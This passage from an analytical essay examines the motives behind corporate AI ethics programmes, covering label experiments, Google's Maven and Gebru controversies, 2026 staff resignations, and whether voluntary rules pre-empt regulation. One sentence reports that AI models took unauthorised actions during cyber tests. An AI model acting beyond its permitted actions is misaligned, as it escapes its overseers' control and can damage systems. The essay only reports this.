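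Participants then bid for a label that would protect them from leaks in a second round. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them. Bidding more than 15 coins (30 cents) made no financial sense, yet people who had used the assistant bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 among those who had not. This is good evidence that people will pay for a signal they can rely on.

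Real labels will probably earn less. Erlei and colleagues point out that their label was a perfect guarantee against a harm that was immediate and easy to calculate. Real privacy leaks may happen years later and cause damage that nobody can price. Researchers have also found that some of Apple's privacy labels don't match developers' policies.

### Whether buyers punish false claims

Claims that are easy to make would become more credible if customers punished companies that lied. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, tested whether customers do this, using claims about AI use, which are related to claims about ethics but not the same. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from an invented company that said it either did or did not use AI. In the scenario, the insurer later covered less of the participants' costs than they had hoped, and they learned whether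 it had really used AI to calculate the cover.

| What the insurer said and did | Attitude to the insurer (1–7) | Likelihood of renewing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Said it used AI, and did | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| Said it used AI, but did not | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| Said it did not use AI, but did | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| Said it did not use AI, and did not | 3.39 | 3.06 |

False boasting made no significant difference. The gap between false and honest denial was large, at 0.97 standard deviations on attitude and 0.78 on the likelihood of renewing. But only the insurer that lied used AI, and people may simply have disliked having AI calculate their cover. Compared with an insurer that used AI and admitted it, the one that lied scored only 0.37 points lower on attitude and 0.09 lower on renewal. If customers are equally forgiving about ethics claims, the fear of losing them won't do much to keep companies honest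 in their published principles.

### Price and performance

People might choose products on price and performance, whatever they tell researchers about trust. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing one, but certification made no clear difference in their own experiment.

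The adviser's returns did affect trust. Half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain, although participants had read that market conditions were partly responsible. A vendor might reasonably conclude that better returns, even those due to luck, would win more customers than a certificate.

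But people who choose on price and performance may still care about safety. The signalling model predicts the same choices when customers care about safety but have no reliable way to compare it. Many people also have little choice, since a job applicant can't pick the software that screens her. Erlei and colleagues' experiment helps to separate indifference from ignorance, because it offered people reliable information, and they paid for it.

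The size of the premium still matters. If consumers would pay only 30 extra for a careful product, even a careful vendor would lose money on an audit that cost 40. Business buyers would probably pay a larger premium, because a faulty system can also expose them to lawsuits and regulatory action. So the wish to win trust explains certificates and indemnities aimed at companies better than it explains ethics pages aimed at the public.

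### The business case for responsible AI

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often tell managers that responsible AI pays for itself in the long run. This is hard to show, because if companies with ethics programmes earn more, the reason may be that profitable companies can afford such programmes. A convincing study would compare the sales of similar certified and uncertified products over time.

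Some of the research also comes from organisations with a stake in the findings. Google sponsored the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2020 report on the business case for responsible AI, and KPMG sells advice on managing AI. Public money paid for some of the label experiments, including those by Tausch and colleagues and de Almeida and colleagues. However, these experiments measured trust and stated intentions, not profit.

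Six of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed described a conflict between fairness and profitability. One senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, teams show senior leaders several options for a model, and the leaders choose mainly on profit. Customers never see the rejected options, so they can't reward a company for choosing a fairer one.

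## Protecting public image and keeping staff

A company with a bad reputation can lose staff, investors and public goodwill even while its customers keep buying, so it has a separate reason to take up AI ethics. Engineers, unlike customers, see the fairer models that their company rejects, and some of them talk to reporters. The evidence about this motive is more direct, because employees have leaked emails, signed petitions and resigned in public.

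### What a good name is worth

An ethics programme may reduce the blame a company receives when its AI system hurts someone, because people ask whether the company was careless or unlucky. If a company's recruitment software turns out to reject qualified women, but the company had already published its tests for bias and set up a review board, it can argue that the fault slipped past a serious effort. Reporters and legislators may go easier on it than on a company that had done neither. The programme has to exist before the harm, since one set up the week after looks like an excuse. This is only an argument about how people assign blame, and Google's history shows much more clearly that the company feared blame than that an ethics programme reduced it.

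A visible ethics programme may also attract employees. A researcher who worries about misuse might turn down a better-paid job to work for a company with a serious safety team, but might leave if she finds the team is for show. Her colleagues may leave too, and she may tell the public what she saw.

Investors may like a company to look safe but worry if it spends too much on safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst said that safety is central to Anthropic's brand and that problems with it could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among business customers. The analyst also told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would slow product releases.

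Anthropic had to address both concerns in the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its stock market listing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its risk factors. US rules require a prospectus to disclose such risks, so the warning is weak evidence of candour. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company.

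### How a promise can backfire

A public promise gives critics a standard to hold the company to. Suppose a scandal normally costs a company 100 in lost goodwill. With a promise in place, the scandal costs only 50 if the company seems to have kept its word, but 150 if outsiders find that it didn't. If *p* is the chance that a scandal exposes a broken promise, the expected cost is:

50 × (1 − *p*) + 150 × *p* = 50 + 100*p*

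With these invented numbers, the promise protects the company only if *p* is below one half. A company can lower *p* by keeping its promises, or by wording them so loosely that nobody can prove a breach. This may be one reason so many AI principles are vague, although a vague promise probably reassures people less.

For a breach to hurt a company, someone also has to notice it and care. In Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's insurance experiment, customers hardly punished the company for a false boast. Employees and campaign groups watch more closely, as they did at Google.

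### Project Maven and the AI Principles, 2018

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. The contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, to sell to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

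That same month Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, emailed a colleague in sales about how to publicise the work. "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI," she wrote, calling weaponised AI "red meat to the media", as Business Insider reported. She also worried in the email about what would happen if the media took up the idea that Google was secretly building AI weapons (Fortune, 2018).

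Li's email is unusually good evidence that a senior person at Google feared for the company's image, because she was writing privately. But the email was about how to announce a contract, and she wrote it months before Google published any principles. She may also have had moral objections to AI weapons.

Google's work on Maven, a military drone project, became public in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter in April saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and that about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reports that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. Greene also said that Google would not choose to take on Maven now because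 of the backlash, according to City A.M.'s *Google backtracks over controversial military drone project Maven*.

Within days, Google published its AI Principles, which banned AI for weapons and illegitimate surveillance. It described them as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In the same post, it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. Greene's division was then pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.

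The timing and Greene's own explanation strongly suggest that Google acted to keep staff and protect its public image. It gave up the kind of work that had angered its employees and kept its other military business. Still, it passed up a follow-on contract, and some managers may have agreed with the protesters all along. The 4,000 signatures would have made it much easier for a manager who disliked weapons work to argue against Maven.

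### The advisory council, 2019

*An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the eight members of Google's short-lived Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

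A group called Googlers Against Transphobia started a petition against James, which nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed, according to Common Dreams (2019). Another member declined the invitation within a week, BloombergQuint reported in *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. On 4 April Google ended the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted". The AI researcher Meredith Whittaker praised the protesters for demanding ethics centred on justice rather than "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry".

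Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and council member, thought the council had a real job to do. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), she wrote that Google had already drafted a face recognition policy and planned to spend a full day of the first meeting having members "stress test" it. Google told her it had picked people who would be forceful and critical. The employees she spoke to seemed deeply disturbed by what the technology could do.

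Google could have consulted the same eight people quietly, so the public announcement suggests that it also wanted credit for asking them. Bryson had accepted a seat and had reason to think well of the council, but she described a specific plan that would have wasted a day if Google only wanted publicity. The closure doesn't show which motive Google had, because a company that cared only about its image would drop an embarrassing council, and one that wanted advice might also give up on members whom staff had petitioned against. The council never met, so nobody learned whether its advice would have changed Google's policy.

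### Timnit Gebru's departure, 2020

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and was well known for research showing that face recognition often misidentified dark-skinned women. In late 2020 Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Fortune (2020) noted that both sides agreed that Google made this request, but they disagreed on whether she then resigned or Google fired her.

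Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains both sides' emails. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that they only asked her for updates for two months. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, a senior manager told her to retract it. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document but could not tell her who had written them.

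Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, replied that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, but reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that it left out recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. Both accounts of the timing could be true, because Gebru may have announced the project early and shared the finished paper late. She asked for the reviewers' names, among other things, and said that if Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. Google treated this as a resignation and cut off her email.

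Academic reviewers often raise objections like Dean's. But the research he wanted the paper to include would have made large language models look better, and Google had developed such models itself. If Gebru described the involvement of public relations staff correctly, it suggests that concern for Google's image played some part in the review, though the reviewers' criticisms may still have been sincere.

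If Google did want to protect its image, it failed badly. More than 1,200 employees signed a petition for Gebru's return, and more than 1,500 academics protested, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On 9 December Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts her departure had raised, but did not concede that Google had treated her wrongly. Critics attacked the apology, Axios reported in *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). The paper alone would probably have attracted much less attention. Google had gained credibility by employing a respected critic, so it had more to lose when she left.

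### The end of the weapons pledge, 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles with three broad ones and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. In the announcement, *Responsible AI*, Google described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should win it. It wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks.

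Google changed its AI principles only weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC compared the new wording with the 2018 commitments and called the change a broken promise. EPIC could make this charge because the old pledge was specific, and critics will find the new wording much harder to use against the company.

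The timing suggests that Google had come to care more about the government's opinion and less about its employees'. Google's managers may also have come to believe that democracies need military AI. The pledge still lasted more than six and a half years, a long time for a promise that no law enforced.

Google's employees had also lost much of their power. In spring 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later rose to about 1,000, compared with 4,000 who had signed the one against Maven. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google told staff it "proudly" worked with the military.

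A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind said that many colleagues hadn't heard about the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher says they wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language, and asked Dean to use his influence against the deal. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots, but the researcher doesn't think he tried to stop the deal.

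Google's Pentagon contract states that the company's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI considers this wording unenforceable (Transformer, *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*). Google may have included it partly to reassure people, since it resembles Google's old pledge but leaves the Pentagon free to decide how to use the technology.

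Refusing would also have hurt the company. When Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. When OpenAI accepted similar terms, staff protested, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Employees can apparently still change a company's plans, at least when customers are angry too.

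### Staff warnings in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while they investigated cases in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests. They paused partly because of such concerns, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

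Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that the post had drawn more than 110 million views within days.

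Coxon's account suggests how a reputation for safety can keep worried employees at a company. An employee who thinks somebody will build dangerous AI anyway may prefer to help the most careful developer do it first. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, similarly said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

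Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He stayed at the company, which he said was "trying its best", and considered the risk from current models low, according to City A.M.'s *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*.

Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Economists would call his warning a credible signal, because someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and kept the money. His early departure shows that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

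David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned from the company and argued in an essay published on 3 October that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He blamed the company's culture rather than any missing rule, and told a radio interviewer that it was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Safety reports help a company show outsiders that it is careful, so readers may trust them less when the person who wrote them says the company is not careful enough.

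Employees who resign in protest are not typical, and most of their colleagues stayed. The July letter is better evidence of wider concern, although its signatories didn't have to give up anything. Companies therefore have good reason to address their ethics programmes to their own staff. It is less clear that staff can make companies slow down for long.

### OpenAI's public language

Companies also choose which words they use to discuss ethics. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (January 2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo examined how OpenAI used "ethics", "safety" and related terms between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications that mentioned ethics. They counted words belonging to 75 concepts, used software to group phrases with similar meanings, and read the passages about ethics.

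The website articles used the following terms this often:

| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, and the word appeared only in his former job title at Uber. Of the 52 research articles OpenAI had filed under "Ethics & Safety", only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research publications, where 31 of 180 (17.2%) used it. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

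OpenAI seems to have adjusted its language to its readers, writing about safety for the public and a little more about ethics for academics. Wilfley and colleagues go further and say they found significant ethics washing. They argue that talk of safety favours technical staff and sidelines questions of justice and the people AI affects.

The counts don't support such a strong conclusion. The study didn't examine OpenAI's conduct, so it can't show whether the company's concern was only for show. An article about racial bias may never use the word "ethics", and the totals also rise when a company publishes more. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, but mostly as a technical term for the rule a program uses to choose its actions. The study does show that OpenAI publicly presented itself as a safety company far more than as an ethical one.

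### The ethics-washing dispute

The charge of ethics washing predates ChatGPT. In his 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner described ethics as the new form of industry self-regulation. The next year, Rodrigo Ochigame argued in The Intercept that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technologies. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen builds on both and on research describing a "virtue economy", in which companies buy credibility from universities.

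Parviainen reports that Oxford University received at least £17 million from Google in the 2010s, mostly for technical research, and that Facebook gave $7.5 million in 2019 for an AI ethics centre in Munich. In 2023 a company could sponsor a leading conference on AI fairness for $75,000, and the organisers would display its logo and thank it aloud. These examples show that companies pay to be associated with ethics research, but not that the money changes what researchers find. Many researchers criticise their sponsors, and a sponsor may even benefit more from funding a critic, because her independence makes the association look better.

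In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that companies use ethics as cover, but objected to critics who then dismiss ethics altogether. She argued that both the companies and these critics reduce ethics to boards and codes, when moral philosophy is a way of working out what people ought to do. The critics need it too, since they can't say that a company has behaved badly without making a moral judgment.

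Another reply is that a selfish act can still do good. Google may have let its Maven contract end only because it feared its employees and the press, but it did stop supplying AI for that drone programme. This was not ethics washing by the usual definition, because Google changed its conduct. However, the Pentagon could look for another supplier, so the protest may have eased the consciences of Google's engineers more than it helped people living under the drones.

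The motive still affects how long the benefit lasts. If Google gave up Maven because it feared an employee revolt, its promise was secure only while employees were able to start another one.

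## How a voluntary programme can head off a law

When Google's staff protested against Project Maven, the company could end the dispute by letting one contract lapse. A law is harder to escape because it binds a company until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down. A company that expects a costly law therefore has a reason to act early, in the hope that legislators will decide the law is unnecessary.

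### The company's calculation

Suppose a company spends an amount *v* on a voluntary programme. A law would cost it *L*, and *p*(*v*) is the chance that the law passes given what the company has spent. The company picks the *v* that makes this total smallest:

*v* + *p*(*v*)*L*

The table works through an illustrative example in which the law would cost the company 100.

| Situation | Cost of programme | Chance of the law | Expected cost of the law | Total |
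|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat, no programme | 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Serious threat, programme | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 |
| Weak threat, no programme | 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Weak threat, programme | 10 | 0 at best | 0 | 10 |

If the threat of a law is serious, the programme saves the company 20, even though a one-in-five chance of the law remains. If the threat is weak, the company would spend 10 to save at most 5, so a company with no other motive would drop the programme once the bill failed.

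If spending 20 instead of 10 would cut the chance of the law only from 0.2 to 0.15, the company's total expected cost would rise to 35, so it would stop at 10. In general, the company keeps spending until one more unit of money lowers the expected cost of the law by exactly one unit, or −*p*′(*v*)*L* = 1. If the law were harsher and *L* were 400, spending 10 would give a total of 90 and spending 20 would give 80, so the company would choose the larger programme. Legislators may therefore get more voluntary effort by threatening a harsher law, as long as companies believe the threat.

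A law usually covers a whole industry, which brings back the free-rider problem. Suppose a law would cost each of ten companies 100, and one company acting alone could cut the chance of it passing from 0.5 to 0.47. That company would spend 10 to save an expected 3. If all ten acted and cut the chance to 0.2, each would spend 10 to save an expected 30, but each would do better still by leaving the other nine to act without it. This is one reason for industries to set up joint programmes with some power over their members, such as the chemical makers' Responsible Care.

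### Making a campaign not worth its cost

The calculation assumes that a programme makes a law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an explanation. In its model, people who want a law have to pay to organise and lobby for it, and they will do so only if they would gain more from the law than the campaign costs.

Companies that want to keep campaigners out of politics make the public better off in advance, so that a law would add less benefit. Economists had already studied how an established firm keeps a rival out of its market, but there the firm typically makes the rival's prospects worse.

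Companies can head off a law with a voluntary programme that is worth less to the public than the law would be. Suppose the law would be worth 80 to the public, and a campaign for it would cost 30 and succeed. Without a programme, campaigning brings a net gain of 50. If companies introduce a programme worth slightly more than 50, the law would add slightly less than 30, so the campaign would cost more than it gained.

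In this example, the public gets a little more than the 50 it would have had after paying for the campaign, the companies escape the stricter law, and neither side spends money fighting the other. Self-regulation can leave society better off in the model because it avoids these costs. How much the companies have to offer depends on the cost of a campaign. If a campaign cost only 10, they would have to provide a programme worth about 70, and if it cost 90, they could safely do nothing.

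The good result depends on campaigners being able to see what the programme is worth. If it appears to be worth 50 but delivers only 20, they don't campaign, and the public is 30 worse off than if they had. The good result also leaves out people who don't know they have a reason to campaign, such as job applicants who never learn that software rejected them. Even a genuine programme can have a drawback. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model of companies, activists and regulators, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

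Maxwell and colleagues tested their idea on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, because they reasoned that a larger membership makes a campaign easier to mount. They found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases.

This is good evidence that companies respond to organised pressure, but weaker evidence of what they were trying to avoid, because conservation groups can organise boycotts as well as lobby. Innes and Sam (2008) list further reasons why a firm might cut pollution voluntarily, including escaping future liability and attracting fewer inspections. The result also links only the threat of a law to voluntary effort, so the theory's other claim, that this effort then prevents laws, needs separate evidence.

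The causation may also run the other way, with the failure of a law leading to a voluntary programme. Governments sometimes run such programmes themselves, offering companies publicity and a little technical help for meeting a target. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that these may be weak tools that governments turn to when political opposition has already made a tax on pollution infeasible. Someone who saw only the agreement and the missing law might wrongly conclude that the agreement had headed off the law.

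### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether people still want an environmental law after learning about companies' voluntary efforts. The experiments involved voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand such laws. The bird conservation society Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists. The questions covered six environmental issues, and the proposed laws were severe, such as a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

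Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which suggests that a few prominent companies can ruin the strategy for the rest by staying out. In a 2019 article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business, Malhotra said such companies send the message that they are solving the problem themselves, so burdensome regulation is unnecessary. One of his examples was that circuit breakers, which halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall sharply, might ward off a tax.

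Later experiments on the general public have mostly found smaller effects, or effects in the other direction. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans in total. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste. Some also learned that Coca-Cola supported or opposed a law that would add a refundable deposit to the price of a bottle. All participants then gave their views on such a law. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morals and credibility, but had no significant effect on support for the law and didn't make Coca-Cola more persuasive for or against it.

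For the second experiment, the researchers chose conditions in which opinions should move easily. The subject was neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Few people have firm views about them, and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this subject. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these chemicals, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 in the comparison between different people and by about 5 in the comparison of the same people's answers.

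The overall effect on support for a law was small because two larger effects pulled in opposite directions. People who read about Walmart's programme were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, and those who thought so supported a law less. Readers were also more likely to think that Walmart wouldn't oppose a law, and those who thought that supported one more.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of a whole industry acting together. They found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check on the information they had been given. But they compared different answers from the same person, and people who want to seem consistent may understate how much their views have changed.

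Two Swiss experiments help explain why results differ. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer surveyed 1,564 people about making companies meet environmental and human rights standards. About 60% wanted the state to intervene. Voluntary action by companies lowered that support, but only credible programmes lowered it much. If this holds for AI, a page of principles won't do much to head off a law, and a company would need something closer to the strict audits that might persuade a careful buyer.

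In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, Kolcava (2022) asked 2,112 people about plastic packaging or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about companies' voluntary efforts, such as retailers' promise to remove 12,000 tonnes of plastic packaging. A third group read the same text about voluntary efforts, then a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing.

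People who read the accusation rated the companies' voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the neutral group did. But neither text changed average support for a law by much. This result suggests that a damaged reputation doesn't easily lead to the public demand for regulation that critics may hope to create by exposing ethics washing.

The effect also differed by political leaning. People on the left wanted less government intervention after reading about voluntary efforts, while people on the right wanted slightly more, although the increase was not significant. Kolcava suggests that people on the right may see a law as a minimum standard that follows what companies have already done. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that the effect depends on politics. In their two studies of contested practices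 like cage-free eggs, company announcements could increase support for a law requiring the practice.

The effect on the general public is probably small and may be in either direction. The later studies didn't test activists or officials. Kim and colleagues note that their experiments provide little evidence on whether a programme makes companies more credible when they lobby regulators, or persuades activists to campaign against firms instead of for laws. Influence on these groups may matter more, because a bill can fail in committee without most voters hearing of it. The evidence for such influence comes mainly from Malhotra and colleagues.

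### What people think about AI rules

No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI company's voluntary programme lowers support for an AI law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. It asked people in seven countries to judge packages of AI rules, and varied the features of each package at random to estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, participants preferred government authority to private authority, whether the AI was used in workplaces, policing or war. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

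People who trusted technology firms were about as likely to support regulation as people who didn't. This suggests that winning the public's trust may not help a company avoid a law, though a correlation can't show what would happen if trust rose.

American polling supports the same conclusion. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute favours regulation, which may have influenced its choice of questions, but the margins are wide.

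The same poll hints that a milder measure can weaken demand for a drastic one. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the pollsters offered standards as an alternative. Malhotra and colleagues found something similar when a modest programme was the alternative to a severe law. But the poll's other answers suggest that most voters don't accept voluntary rules as a substitute for required ones.

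### Voluntary practice as a step towards law

Voluntary programmes can also make laws more likely. Legislators often hesitate to require something that nobody has tried, because it may prove impossible or too expensive. Once several companies publish safety tests, a legislator can cite them as proof that such tests are feasible, borrow their definitions, and argue that the remaining companies should do the same. Evers found that European Commission officials saw voluntary AI rules this way before 2020.

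A programme may also make the company itself less hostile to a law. A developer that already employs testers and keeps records has less to change when the law arrives, and may find that legislators have written the law around its own methods. In terms of the cost model, *L* then depends on *v* as well. Suppose the programme costs 10 as before, but raises the chance of a law from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the cost of that law from 100 to 50. The company's total is:

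10 + 0.6 × 50 = 40

This is still less than the 50 the company would expect to pay if it did nothing. A company can therefore gain from a programme even when the programme makes regulation more likely, so the gain doesn't show that the programme makes a law less likely.

Some companies may want the law because it would make free-riders pay for testing too. Innes and Sam mention a less innocent strategy, in which a firm cuts its own pollution to bring about tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs. A large developer might likewise welcome rules that it can afford and a start-up can't. Such a law could still protect the public, even though its supporters, like its opponents, would have mixed motives.

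A company that goes first risks stricter treatment from regulators. Dana and Nadler cite research in which regulators demand more from firms that have advertised how green they are, presumably because those firms have shown they can comply cheaply. An AI developer that expects the same may keep quiet about the useful safety work it does.

### How to tell the two effects apart

The two theories differ on what companies will do when a bill appears and what the resulting law will contain. The comparison below is an inference from the theories, which nobody has yet tested on AI in this form.

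| What to look at | If the programme heads off a law | If it is a step towards a law |
|---|---|---|
| What companies tell legislators | The programme makes a law unnecessary | The programme shows that a law can work |
| A bill requiring only what companies already do | They oppose it, or use it to replace a stricter bill | They accept it even with no stricter bill in sight |
| The law that eventually passes, if any | It asks for less than legislators first proposed | It borrows the programme's terms and adds penalties |

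A voluntary programme's effect can differ from what the company intended. A company might publish a safety policy to persuade legislators not to regulate it, and the legislators might then copy the policy into a bill. Companies' statements are evidence of their aims, but the text of the law is better evidence of the programme's effect.

Counting how often laws follow programmes can't show whether programmes prevent laws, because companies start programmes when they expect a law. In the first example, companies facing a serious threat ran a programme and cut the chance of a law from 50% to 20%, while those facing a weak threat did nothing and had a 5% chance. Laws would be four times as common where companies had programmes, which could wrongly suggest that programmes encourage legislation.

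Researchers could avoid this trap by looking for programmes that companies adopted for unrelated reasons. If a developer changed its practices worldwide because of an EU rule, for instance, legislators in American states would face a more careful company without having threatened it with a law. Researchers could then compare states where that developer matters a lot with states where it hardly matters, and see which passed their own laws sooner.

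## What AI companies did when laws were proposed

Since 2018, legislators have proposed enough AI laws to make these tests usable. The companies involved usually had their own voluntary programmes, and outsiders can compare their lobbying records with their public statements.

### Facial recognition, 2018 to 2020

In July 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that governments should regulate facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image to a known person. Gebru's research on its errors with dark-skinned women had appeared earlier that year. In December Smith asked legislators to act in 2019. He said a law should require vendors to let outsiders test their products for accuracy and bias, people to review decisions with serious consequences, and police to get a court order before tracking a particular person in public, except in an emergency. Microsoft adopted similar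 principles for itself.

In March 2020 Washington State, where Microsoft is based, passed a law for public agencies with all three features. Its sponsor, State Senator Joe Nguyen, was a program manager at Microsoft. Many of Washington's part-time legislators have other jobs, so his job there doesn't show that Microsoft wrote the bill. But Smith praised the law as a breakthrough, while the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, which wanted a moratorium, opposed it.

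Microsoft had asked for a law on facial recognition and supported one when it came, which counts against the idea that it wanted no regulation. But it also had reason to fear a ban. In May 2019 San Francisco had banned its agencies from using the technology, and the European Commission was considering a temporary ban. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued against a ban in January 2020, saying that regulators should use a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver. A law that lets police use facial recognition under conditions keeps the market open, so Microsoft's support fits both a sincere wish for rules and a wish to avoid stricter ones.

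Public pressure then achieved more than the law had. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, three companies announced limits within four days of each other:

| Company | Date | Announcement | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June 2020 | It no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition | A small line of business |
| Amazon | 10 June 2020 | Police could not use its Rekognition software for a year | Existing police customers |
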